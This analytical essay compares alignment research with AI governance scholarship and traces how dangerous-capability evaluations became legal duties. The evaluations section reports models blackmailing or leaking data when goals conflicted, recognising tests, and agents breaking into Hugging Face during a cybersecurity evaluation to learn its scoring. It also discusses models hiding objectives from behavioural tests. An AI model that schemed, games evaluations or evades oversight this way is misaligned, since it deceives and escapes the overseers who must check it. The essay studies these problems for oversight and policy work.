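Asatani and colleagues tested whether leading climate modellers are cited for their subject matter or for their standing. They paired 2,450 of the modellers' papers with papers on very similar topics by other scientists. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the leading modellers' papers and 28.1% of the others. The researchers think close relationships between the leading modellers and policymakers may explain the gap. Of the 258 leading modellers, 97 had helped write reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which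 assesses climate research for governments, so some of them had helped write the kind of document that cites them.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of reputation. The researchers chose the leading group by counting how many policy-cited papers each scientist had written. Unless the matched papers were separate from those used to choose the group, the group's papers would come out ahead even if reputation made no difference. Matching by topic also doesn't control for quality, and papers on the same topic can differ greatly in how useful they are to an official. A fairer test would be to identify the leading scientists from one period and compare the papers they wrote in the next.

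Personal standing may still matter a good deal. A paper's average chance of being cited by an intergovernmental body was 0.71%, but it was above 10% if one of its authors had already written at least eight papers that such bodies cited. If the same holds for AI, an alignment result is more likely to reach policymakers when one of its authors is someone they already consult, whatever its merits.

A paper's reference list also strongly predicted whether intergovernmental bodies would cite it. The chance was 0.25% for papers that cited nothing those bodies had cited, and 30% for papers that cited more than eight such works. Papers on policy questions tend to cite other policy-relevant work, and officials would be more interested in them anyway, so this does not show that alignment researchers could reach officials by adding governance papers to their references.

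### An early search for arXiv papers

*MAIR* (2021), which predates most current AI laws, describes how researchers in Warsaw searched policy documents for AI preprints without relying on Overton. In March 2021, they downloaded the documents from two public collections, one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the other by the British charity Nesta. They checked 196 documents against 164,105 AI papers on arXiv and recorded a link if a document contained a paper's arXiv number, or its title together with an author's surname.

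The search found 202 citation links from 37 documents to 146 papers. About four in five documents cited none of the papers, and fewer than one paper in a thousand was cited.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much research the documents used. The search covered only papers on arXiv, so a strategy with a hundred references to economics journals could count as citing nothing. It could also miss a reference if the title was misspelt. The two collections depended on people adding documents by hand, which *MAIR* names as a limit on what the analysis can show. The search treated AI as a single field, so the totals don't show whether any of the 146 papers concerned alignment.

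The researchers looked more closely at the 742 papers they had collected on explainable AI. Seven policy documents cited 16 of these papers, 23 times in all. Nearly half of the 16 were among the 20 most influential in the collection, by a score that rises when other influential papers cite a work. Random selections from the papers available at the time scored much lower. So the few policymakers who cited this research mostly chose papers that were already prominent within it.

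### Which research reaches AI policy

Larger studies also find that policymakers favour prominent work. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta González, 2025) examined nearly 150,000 articles on many policy topics and found that scholarly citations were the strongest predictor of policy citations. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton to study AI policy documents. It found that their number had grown substantially since 2018, and that the research they cited came mainly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Overton's software works best on journal articles, which may account for part of this pattern. But if the pattern is even roughly right, it puts alignment research at a disadvantage, because most of that research appears at conferences or as preprints.

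Policymakers also cite some disciplines far more than others. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, found that by mid-2020 policy documents had cited 12.34% of social sciences and humanities papers from 2010 to 2019, but only 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. Across all fields, they had cited 4.38% of journal articles and 0.43% of conference papers. In public administration, which is closely related to governance scholarship, the share reached 45% in 2005, according to Evidence & Policy Blog's *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?* (2025), though that figure covers a different period and only 41 journals.

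These percentages cover policy documents on every subject, and computer science may well be cited more often in documents about AI. Cao and colleagues found that the social sciences provided substantial support for AI policy in many areas, and that the natural sciences were becoming more important.

Murat and colleagues found that governments make the most references to research because they publish so many documents. But a document from an intergovernmental body or a think tank is several times more likely to cite research at all. Among intergovernmental bodies, Asatani and colleagues found that large organisations such as the United Nations and the World Bank tended to cite a paper before smaller, specialised ones did. Reports that assess a whole field for governments, such as those of the IPCC or the International AI Safety Report, can also cite research before smaller organisations do.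 Think tanks may be more selective. Tran and colleagues mention a study of US congressional committees and think tanks, which found that those aligned with different parties cited largely different research. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

None of these studies separates alignment research from other AI research. Their narrowest relevant categories are computer science, data science and AI, and explainable AI, and none of these distinguishes an alignment paper from one on image recognition or medical prediction. Policy citations also lag behind new research. Szomszor and Adie found that the research cited in policy documents between 2000 and 2020 was about ten years old on average, older than much of the alignment literature. A low count today could therefore mean that officials ignore alignment research, have not caught up with it, or read it in forms the software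 cannot match.

A direct test would start from a list of papers instead of a list of policy documents. Researchers could begin with the 1,780 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected and separate the alignment papers from the rest. They could then search AI policy documents for each title and preprint number, and for links to the company web pages where some of the work appeared. If policymakers cited these papers at the rate that Fang and colleagues found for mathematics and computer science, only about 17 of the 1,780 would turn up. That is too small a sample for statistics, but someone could read every passage that cites the papers and check what officials took from them.

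## Reasons for the separation: fieldwork, surveys and publishing practice

Counts of papers and citations can show that two fields are separate but not why. People who have studied these fields, or who work in them, suggest five causes: the two sides may ask different questions, publish in different places and at different speeds, accept different kinds of evidence, earn promotions differently, and distrust each other. The fullest evidence comes from a study of the AI safety community and another of how AI researchers and policy documents define AI, but neither compares alignment researchers with governance scholars.

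### Different questions, and different ideas of AI

Researchers look for work that helps answer their own questions. If one person asks how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers and another asks who is liable when it does, they may have little use for each other's references. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar contrast between ethics researchers, who have long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers, who mostly try to anticipate the risks of more capable systems.

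The two sides may not mean the same thing by "AI". Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) sorted definitions of AI using a scheme from a standard textbook in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. Human-type definitions compare a machine with people, for instance by calling AI the imitation of human intelligence, while ideal-type definitions describe a system that reasons correctly or acts effectively towards a goal, whether or not it resembles a person.

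Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, recruiting mainly through mailing lists. Only 18 of the 98 people in the first survey wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of those definitions were ideal-type. In the second survey, 86 people chose between ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred an ideal-type one. They also read 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019, in which 57% of the definitions were human-type. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

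Krafft and colleagues worry that defining AI by comparison with humans draws attention away from tools already in use and towards hypothetical machines. In their first survey, 80% of the researchers counted automated licence-plate readers as AI, but earlier fieldwork had found city employees who did not. If those employees had to apply a law on AI, they might not apply it to the plate readers. Such a translation failure would matter, but Krafft and colleagues do not identify a law that failed in this way.

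The gap is also narrower than the headline figures suggest. About a third of the researchers in the second survey preferred a human-type definition, and about two in five policy definitions were not human-type. Some of the policy documents are by companies that also do AI research, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. In the study's own examples, the ideal-type definition of behaviour came from a policy body, the European Commission, and the human-type one came from a research institute, the Alan Turing Institute. Krafft and colleagues recommend a definition by the OECD, so at least one policy body had already written one that suited researchers.

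Many citations are probably missing because the two fields study different questions, and most of these omissions are harmless. That does not explain why the fields rarely cite each other on questions they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics have common concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance mechanisms.

### Where each side publishes, and how fast

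*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community formed and sustains itself. It calls the community an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The community's founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

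They analysed four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover the community's ideas in a university club, follow them on a forum, choose a job at an AI company because of them, and then read new safety papers on the same forum. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on the study, highlights the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which a newcomer from a law faculty would lack.

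Ahmed and colleagues also found members of the community throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, which complicates the idea of a split between technical and policy people. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the researcher Jacob Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on US congressional fellowships. The community therefore has its own governance specialists, and its boundary may separate some governance researchers from others. Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in depth, so they cannot say whether this one is unusually closed.

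Alignment researchers chose online publishing deliberately. According to an encyclopedia entry, *AI Alignment Forum*, the founders of the forum, which opened in 2018, wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. On LessWrong, a related forum, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts up or down. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that votes from users with higher standing on the site count for more, and that 56.5% of members work in computing. This process does filter contributions, but it mostly reflects the judgement of technical people who are already members.

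Governance scholars mostly use slower channels. The table gives typical arrangements, with many exceptions.

| Form | Who checks it first | Usual wait | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Moderators, then voters | Hours or days | Alignment researchers |
| Preprint | Moderators, without full peer review | Days | Technical researchers, some social scientists |
| Machine-learning conference paper | Expert reviewers | Several months | Technical researchers |
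| US law review article | Mostly student editors | Several months to a year | Legal scholars, lawyers, judges |
| Government report | Officials | Months or longer | Officials, think tanks |

Alignment researchers can finish an argument on a forum before a law review has edited an article on the same subject. By the time the article appears, the developer may have replaced the model it discusses. Legal scholars can cite forum posts, but they have to know the posts exist and decide how far to trust them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers who skip formal papers to save time, and academics who are suspicious of the results.

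In 2020, Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting safety work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. That is less true now, as Silva and Oduro found that safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers at the conferences they studied. Social scientists also publish faster than the table might suggest. In November 2023, months before their study appeared in a journal, Ahmed and colleagues posted a version on SSRN, a preprint server popular with legal scholars and social scientists. If slow and separate publishing channels were the main reason the two fields rarely cite each other, cross-citation should be increasing, but nobody has measured whether it is.

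### arXiv's rules on position papers and monthly submissions

Both communities use arXiv, which has tightened its rules twice since 2025. Under the first change, authors submitting a review article (a survey of earlier work) or a position paper (an argument for a view) to the computer science section must first show that a journal or conference has accepted it after peer review. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that this is mostly stricter enforcement of existing rules, and that AI has made papers without new results quick to write.

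This rule probably affects governance scholars more. An alignment paper usually reports an experiment, whereas a paper on how to license AI developers may consist entirely of argument. Most US law reviews have no formal peer review, so acceptance by one may not meet arXiv's requirement. Governance studies with new data, such as interviews or systematic comparisons of laws, should not be affected. Alignment researchers who write conceptual essays face the same obstacle, although they also have forums where readers want such essays.

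SocArXiv, an alternative server for social science preprints, closed to many of the same authors at about that time. In November 2025 it paused submissions on AI topics. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that for about three months it turned away papers on AI models and theories of AI's future, and accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. Authors can also post on SSRN, but computer scientists are less likely to look there.

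On October 1, 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

The cap is more likely to restrict technical researchers, who publish more often, but they can also avoid it more easily. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. At two papers each, a team of six could still post twelve a month. A legal scholar who writes alone can't do this, but will rarely finish three papers in a month. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, as the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer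 (2026) noted, so a scholar whose position paper is rejected under the earlier rule has used half of that month's allowance.

The cap did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 in October. The separation is older than both rules, so they did not cause it. But the rule on position papers makes it harder for governance scholars to put an argument where alignment researchers will come across it.

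### What counts as evidence

Suppose a panel of forecasters puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 5%. Many safety researchers would treat this as useful, if imperfect, evidence. A lawyer might object that it doesn't show who has been harmed or who caused the harm. A safety researcher might in turn dismiss interviews with thirty people denied benefits by an automated system, because the interviews don't give an error rate.

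The fieldwork supports parts of this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues saw the safety community produce knowledge through four activities, two of which, forecasting and prize competitions, have little standing in legal scholarship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast probabilistic models of risk with accounts of harm that start from social structures. They add that each community polices whose work counts as "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

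*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) examines a similar hierarchy inside AI ethics. It argues that quantitative and technical practices can make personal experience seem illegitimate as evidence. As a remedy, it proposes "humble technical practices", which make the limits of their knowledge explicit. For example, a refusal score could come with a clear statement of the languages it covers, which would help regulators as much as critics.

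Standards of evidence also vary within each community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. It describes a field more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. Interviewees said the field's mistakes included insularity, neglect of policy and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. Some governance scholars count and code documents much as computer scientists do. Standards of evidence may therefore explain why particular groups ignore each other, but they do not neatly separate alignment from governance.

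### Careers and money

Universities tend to reward researchers for publishing in their own discipline's journals and conferences, so machine-learning researchers and law professors gain little from publishing in each other's venues. Someone who learns the other field's methods may spend a year on work that neither department values. This is perhaps the most intuitive of the five causes, but the evidence for it is largely anecdotal.

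Jenna Burrell, who edited a journal issue on AI and power with Metcalf, told Hendrix that she had collected papers that were struggling to find a publisher. A conference had rejected one of her own. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often complained that such papers were too negative about the computing community or generalised too much about it. But the editors had asked specifically for papers that had struggled to get published, so their experience does not show that reviewers reject critical papers more often than other papers.

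Grants may create other incentives. Ahmed became interested in the safety community partly because of the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed projects in 2022. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors saw the fund's money as an ordinary grant and used it to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the fund.

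Funding does not seem to determine what people publish, though. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that funding for governance outpaced the field's publications. Research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, attracted about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. AI companies pay many interpretability researchers' salaries, which grant totals exclude. Governance funders may similarly have paid for fellowships and advice instead of papers. If so, citation counts understate the contact that funders supported between the two fields.

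Some alignment researchers want more conventional rewards. *An alignment journal* announces plans for a peer-reviewed journal that would pay and name its reviewers, who would also write an abstract putting each paper in context. These abstracts could help readers from other fields. But the journal is meant for foundational alignment research that existing outlets serve poorly, and it could just as easily become another publication that governance scholars don't read.

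### Mistrust and the distraction dispute

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some prominent ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm companies were already causing.

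Roytburg and Miller call this objection the "Distraction Argument". The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, and that work on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from addressing harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. Ahmed made a similar point to Hendrix in 2024. She argued that policymakers who listen to people speculating about future risks have less time for problems with solutions they could test now.

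Lazar and Nelson were less hostile in their 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* They noted that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They proposed broadening AI safety to study the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. They thought purely technical work would fail even against the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

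The distraction charge depends on two premises: that the future harm is unlikely or too uncertain to act on, and that work against it comes at the expense of work against present harm. Alignment researchers reject the first premise. Even a small chance of a very large harm could justify some research. These researchers also increasingly experiment on existing models, as in the work on emergent misalignment, so they can observe bad answers rather than speculate about them.

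The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Silva and Oduro found that research on race did not grow as safety research did at the conferences they studied. This is consistent with the charge, but it does not show that safety took people or money that would otherwise have gone to research on race. In the first survey by Krafft and colleagues, 83% of AI researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant to AI research, and 42% agreed that existential threats were. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter must have agreed with both. People can therefore be concerned about both kinds of harm, though a limited budget may still force a choice between them.

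Harding and Kirk-Giannini question the opposition between AI ethics and AI safety, since they count work on bias, like work on catastrophe, as AI safety. Under this definition there is no reason to treat ethics researchers as outsiders, but a funder with one grant left still has to choose between the two groups.

The opposite complaint is that critics of AI offer nothing an engineer can implement. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Scoping Argument": a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally sound but leave unclear what anyone should change in a model's design or training. The complaint is fair when critics don't specify those changes.

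But many useful remedies do not involve changing the model. Burrell told Hendrix that companies can consult users before and during design, and that regulators can forbid automated decisions in some settings. She cited the EU's data protection law, which lets people who object to certain automated decisions have a human review them. A company can provide that review by hiring people and giving them the power to overrule the system, but an engineer cannot add the right to a training objective. Governance scholars specialise in such remedies, so an alignment researcher who accepts only changes to the model will miss much of what they offer.

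Secrecy about affiliations has made the mistrust worse. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest omitting or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. But there is less reason to be suspicious of a few wealthy donors than in 2022. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

Open hostility is also rare in print. Nearly all the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified were disengaged rather than confrontational. Mistrust may keep some people silent, but it probably doesn't explain most of the silence, because so many of those papers cover narrow technical topics with no reason to mention the other field.

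### Whether separation does any harm

Some separation is useful. A researcher who had to master both contract law and the mathematics of neural networks would probably learn neither well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more cooperation but warn against a forced synthesis, because communities that work independently can pursue different lines of inquiry. If they then reach the same conclusion, that conclusion is more credible than if they had copied each other. Disengagement can also let people do technical work without first settling a political argument. Intermediaries such as the International AI Safety Report can carry results to people who never read the original papers.

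The usual reply is that separated fields waste time reinventing each other's ideas. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) documents a clear case from a different pair of fields, machine learning and educational testing. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers in the United States worked out mathematical definitions of a fair test. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whatever group they belong to. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups would succeed at a college. If the college uses a test and admits 80 of these applicants from one group and 60 from the other, the test fails Cole's condition.

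Machine-learning researchers proposed essentially the same condition in 2016, under the name "equality of opportunity". Testing researchers had also found in the 1970s that plausible definitions of fairness can conflict, and machine-learning researchers had to show this again for their own systems.

The second discovery had some value. The newer work added methods for adjusting modern classifiers, which the older papers could not have included, and it is mildly reassuring that two fields arrived at the same condition. But the testing researchers had already spent years arguing over which definition to use and had learned that statistics alone could not settle the matter, and machine-learning researchers could have started from there.

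Because the fields were separate, researchers lost time and missed a useful warning, but the parallel history contains no example of a rule, a budget or a decision about a model that would have been different if they had known the older work. Intermediaries didn't prevent the duplication either, since Hutchinson and Mitchell connected the two literatures three years after machine-learning researchers had built their own version.

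## Evaluations: from research method to legal duty

Machine-learning researchers lost time by overlooking the older work on fair tests, but no law is known to be worse as a result. The stakes are higher for evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Within about two years, the idea spread from a small group of alignment researchers to European law. The researchers had attached conditions to their results, but lawmakers and officials kept only some of them, which affects how thoroughly a company must test a model.

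### The first tests and their conditions

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, set up a team called ARC Evals to test language models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at these tasks. It added that the testers could not fine-tune the model and had not used the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways.

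Two months later, Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper separates whether a model can do something dangerous from whether it is inclined to. The co-authors included Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and governance scholars such as Markus Anderljung and Noam Kolt, so both communities helped develop the idea almost from the start.

Three conditions limit what such a test can show. First, a test records what a model did, so it sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions.

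Results also depend on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to bring out what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20% of attempts. Testers who give it one attempt will probably record a failure, but if they give it five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. More computing time, better software tools and fine-tuning could raise that chance further.

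Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals came into conflict. The models could tell tests from real use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (known as ARC Evals until late 2023) investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

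Companies soon tied tests to decisions about safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each names model abilities that would call for stronger safeguards and describes how the company will look for those abilities. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever effective training computation grew fourfold, with a safety margin in case the model improved between tests.

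At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether a model had crossed them, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. The commitments mention internal and external evaluations, but they set no standard for elicitation and do not address models that recognise when they are being tested.

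### What the legal texts require

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends largely on the computation used in training. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To identify and reduce systemic risks, they must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

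None of the three conditions appears in this provision. A regulator could argue that "the state of the art" includes them, since any competent tester now knows about all three. The word "standardised" is less helpful, because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed protocol, and elicitation that was thorough one year may be weak the next.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplied the details in July of that year. Independent experts drafted this code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) in consultation with companies and others. Its chapter on safety and security treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle. Signatories accept that they will often need methods that are at least state-of-the-art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. If a model's failure on a test sets only a lower bound on its ability, a weaker test can rarely rule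 anything out conclusively, so this exception should seldom apply.

An appendix to the Code covers elicitation and recognition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Their efforts must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the developer expects people to use it. Examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, which ARC Evals could not do with GPT-4.

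METR (2025) turned the Code into a template for companies' safety frameworks. The template calls for safety margins, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and scientific standards of reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. A test has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions of the test, and external validity if the result also holds outside them. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced both terms in 1957 for experiments in social settings, so the template gives AI developers standards from social science.

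The Code is less precise about outside testers. It calls for "appropriate" access to the model but does not define the term, so a company could offer testers a week of typed questions when they think they need a month and the right to fine-tune the model.

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Providers may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in another way (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code.

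The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act still exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that keeps a powerful model for internal research may therefore be able to argue that the duty does not apply yet.

California took a different approach with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of the assessments and disclose the extent to which third parties took part. The law does not specify which tests developers must run or how much effort they must put into them. A developer could let a model try each task only once and still comply,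 as long as its published framework allowed this.

SB 53 does draw one distinction that evaluators would recognise. Developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to undermine their controls, but not if this happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Without that exception, developers would have a reason not to look for deception.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the safety claims of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, but removed the means of checking them. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party safety determinations and a way to shut a model down. They are right that SB 53 does not require outside verification. They also list civil penalties among the things it dropped, but SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer that breaks its own framework.

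| Text | A failed test does not prove inability | Testers must try hard | A model may recognise the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024), voluntary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Only through "the state of the art" | Only through "the state of the art" | Only through "the state of the art" |
| EU Code (2025), one way to comply | Safety margins, in METR's template | Required | Signatories must minimise deception |
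| California's SB 53, in force | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, apart from incident reports |

The longest and most technical document preserved the conditions best. That may be because people who understood the tests contributed to it, or because an appendix has more room for detail than a statute.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can satisfy all three conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists and social scientists say a test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named for.

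Suppose a regulator restricts any model that scores above 80 on a test of "ability to carry out cyberattacks", which consists of 100 exam questions about computer security. Model A answers 90 correctly and Model B answers 70, so the regulator restricts A. Experts then give each model control of a computer and ask it to break into 20 practice networks. Model A succeeds twice, while Model B, which its developer trained for long tasks, succeeds 11 times. The regulator restricted the wrong model because the exam measured knowledge of security, and more attempts at the exam would not have fixed this.

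Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring contested ideas such as democracy. Researchers start with a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a term. They narrow it to an explicit definition, design an instrument to measure what they have defined, and use it to obtain measurements.

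In the cyberattack example, the background concept is everything people might mean by the ability to carry out an attack. An explicit definition might be "gaining control of a network without its owner's permission". Anyone who wrote this down would see that an exam measures it poorly. The regulator went straight from the loose term to the exam, the kind of shortcut Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to avoid. Separating the levels also helps people locate a disagreement. A lawyer may object to the definition without knowing how to build a practice network, and an engineer who improves that network need not take a position on the lawyer's objection.

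Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) counted how often researchers neglect construct validity. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) from leading machine-learning and NLP conferences. Around half aimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining them clearly. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models.

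One of their examples concerns mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model may do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so the score is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than it seems.

The lack of statistical tests would matter if a legal duty depended on a score. Suppose two models answer 82 and 78 of 100 questions correctly, and the legal threshold is 80. If the questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked, the difference between the scores has a standard error of nearly six points. The four-point gap could easily be due to chance, yet the law would treat the models differently.

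The review covers academic benchmarks, whereas companies often use private tests, expert trials and simulated attacks to look for dangerous abilities. The 16% figure therefore cannot be applied to companies' evaluations for the EU or California, though it reflects the habits of the field that supplies many of the methods.

AI evaluations can be scarce even where social scientists know the subject best, as in foreign policy. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract. They matched terms for AI, evaluation methods and statecraft, and used language models to help judge the 1,370 best candidates. They found 12 relevant papers, about 0.015% of the records.

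Only five of the 12 evaluate AI on real questions of statecraft, such as whether models escalate a crisis in a war game or show bias about disputed territory. The other seven use strategy games, chiefly the board game Diplomacy. These games are a clear case of doubtful construct validity, because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a winner, while real diplomats can change the rules, conceal what they want and disagree about what counts as success. Pozniak and Sania draw on political scientists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Putnam to explain these differences, and on Shevlane and colleagues for the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

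The 0.015% figure exaggerates the gap, because most of the records were ordinary AI papers on topics unrelated to foreign policy. The screening may also have excluded some relevant papers. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 excluded records and found no relevant ones, but if those 500 were a random sample, up to 0.6% of all excluded records, or about 470 papers, could still be relevant. Governments may also hold classified evaluations, which a search of public literature could not find.

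They propose starting with the work officials do instead of with a model. Evaluators would break foreign policy into bounded tasks, such as detecting signs of escalation or checking the wording of a draft agreement, and specify the human's role in each. They would then compare people working alone, models working alone and the two together. Diplomats would need to help define success, and technical researchers would need to build the tests.

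### The argument that behaviour is not enough

Seth and Sankarapu make a more fundamental objection to current practice. They argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, and that behavioural tests cannot provide it. If a model conceals a hidden objective whenever it is being tested, it produces the same results as a model without one, so no number of these tests can distinguish the two.

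They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate to show that a model has a certain ability or meets a stated limit on bias.

To compare laws, they rank types of access to a model, from its outputs, to its documentation, to partial and then full access to its internal workings. For each legal instrument, they compare the access needed to produce the required evidence with the access that independent testers normally have. The difference is the "audit gap". They apply this method to 21 instruments and discuss seven in detail. They judge that better access arrangements could close the gap under Article 55, but that the gap under SB 53 is beyond the tools testers now use at scale. They rate Singapore's testing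 scheme best because it breaks broad principles into specific tests.

The ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate a model to identify and reduce risks, but not to prove that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu infer the stronger demand from what they think the evidence must establish. Their summary table lists the same type of access for Article 55 and SB 53, so the different ratings must come from a further judgement about each law's claims. They acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text.

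A second problem is that their measure of available access counts only what testers routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out the Commission's power to demand access under Article 92, which the Commission could not enforce until August 2026. Experts appointed by the Commission might see much more than outputs, but they would still need methods for interpreting what they saw.

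They themselves consider the best reply to their central argument: regulators need useful probabilities, not certainty. On this view, developers can combine good behavioural tests with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation regulators also accept evidence that falls short of proof.

The strength of this reply depends on how often a test exposes a hidden objective when a model has one. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their test never flags a model without one. If the test exposes 80% of hidden objectives, a pass is useful evidence because it lowers the chance to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. But if models usually recognise the test and it exposes only 5%, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5%.

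Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail. Unlike AI regulators, aviation regulators have a good idea whether their figure in the example is closer to 80% or 5%. Researchers can try to estimate the figure for AI by training models with known hidden objectives and counting how many testers find, but a model that acquired its objective by accident might hide it better than these models do.

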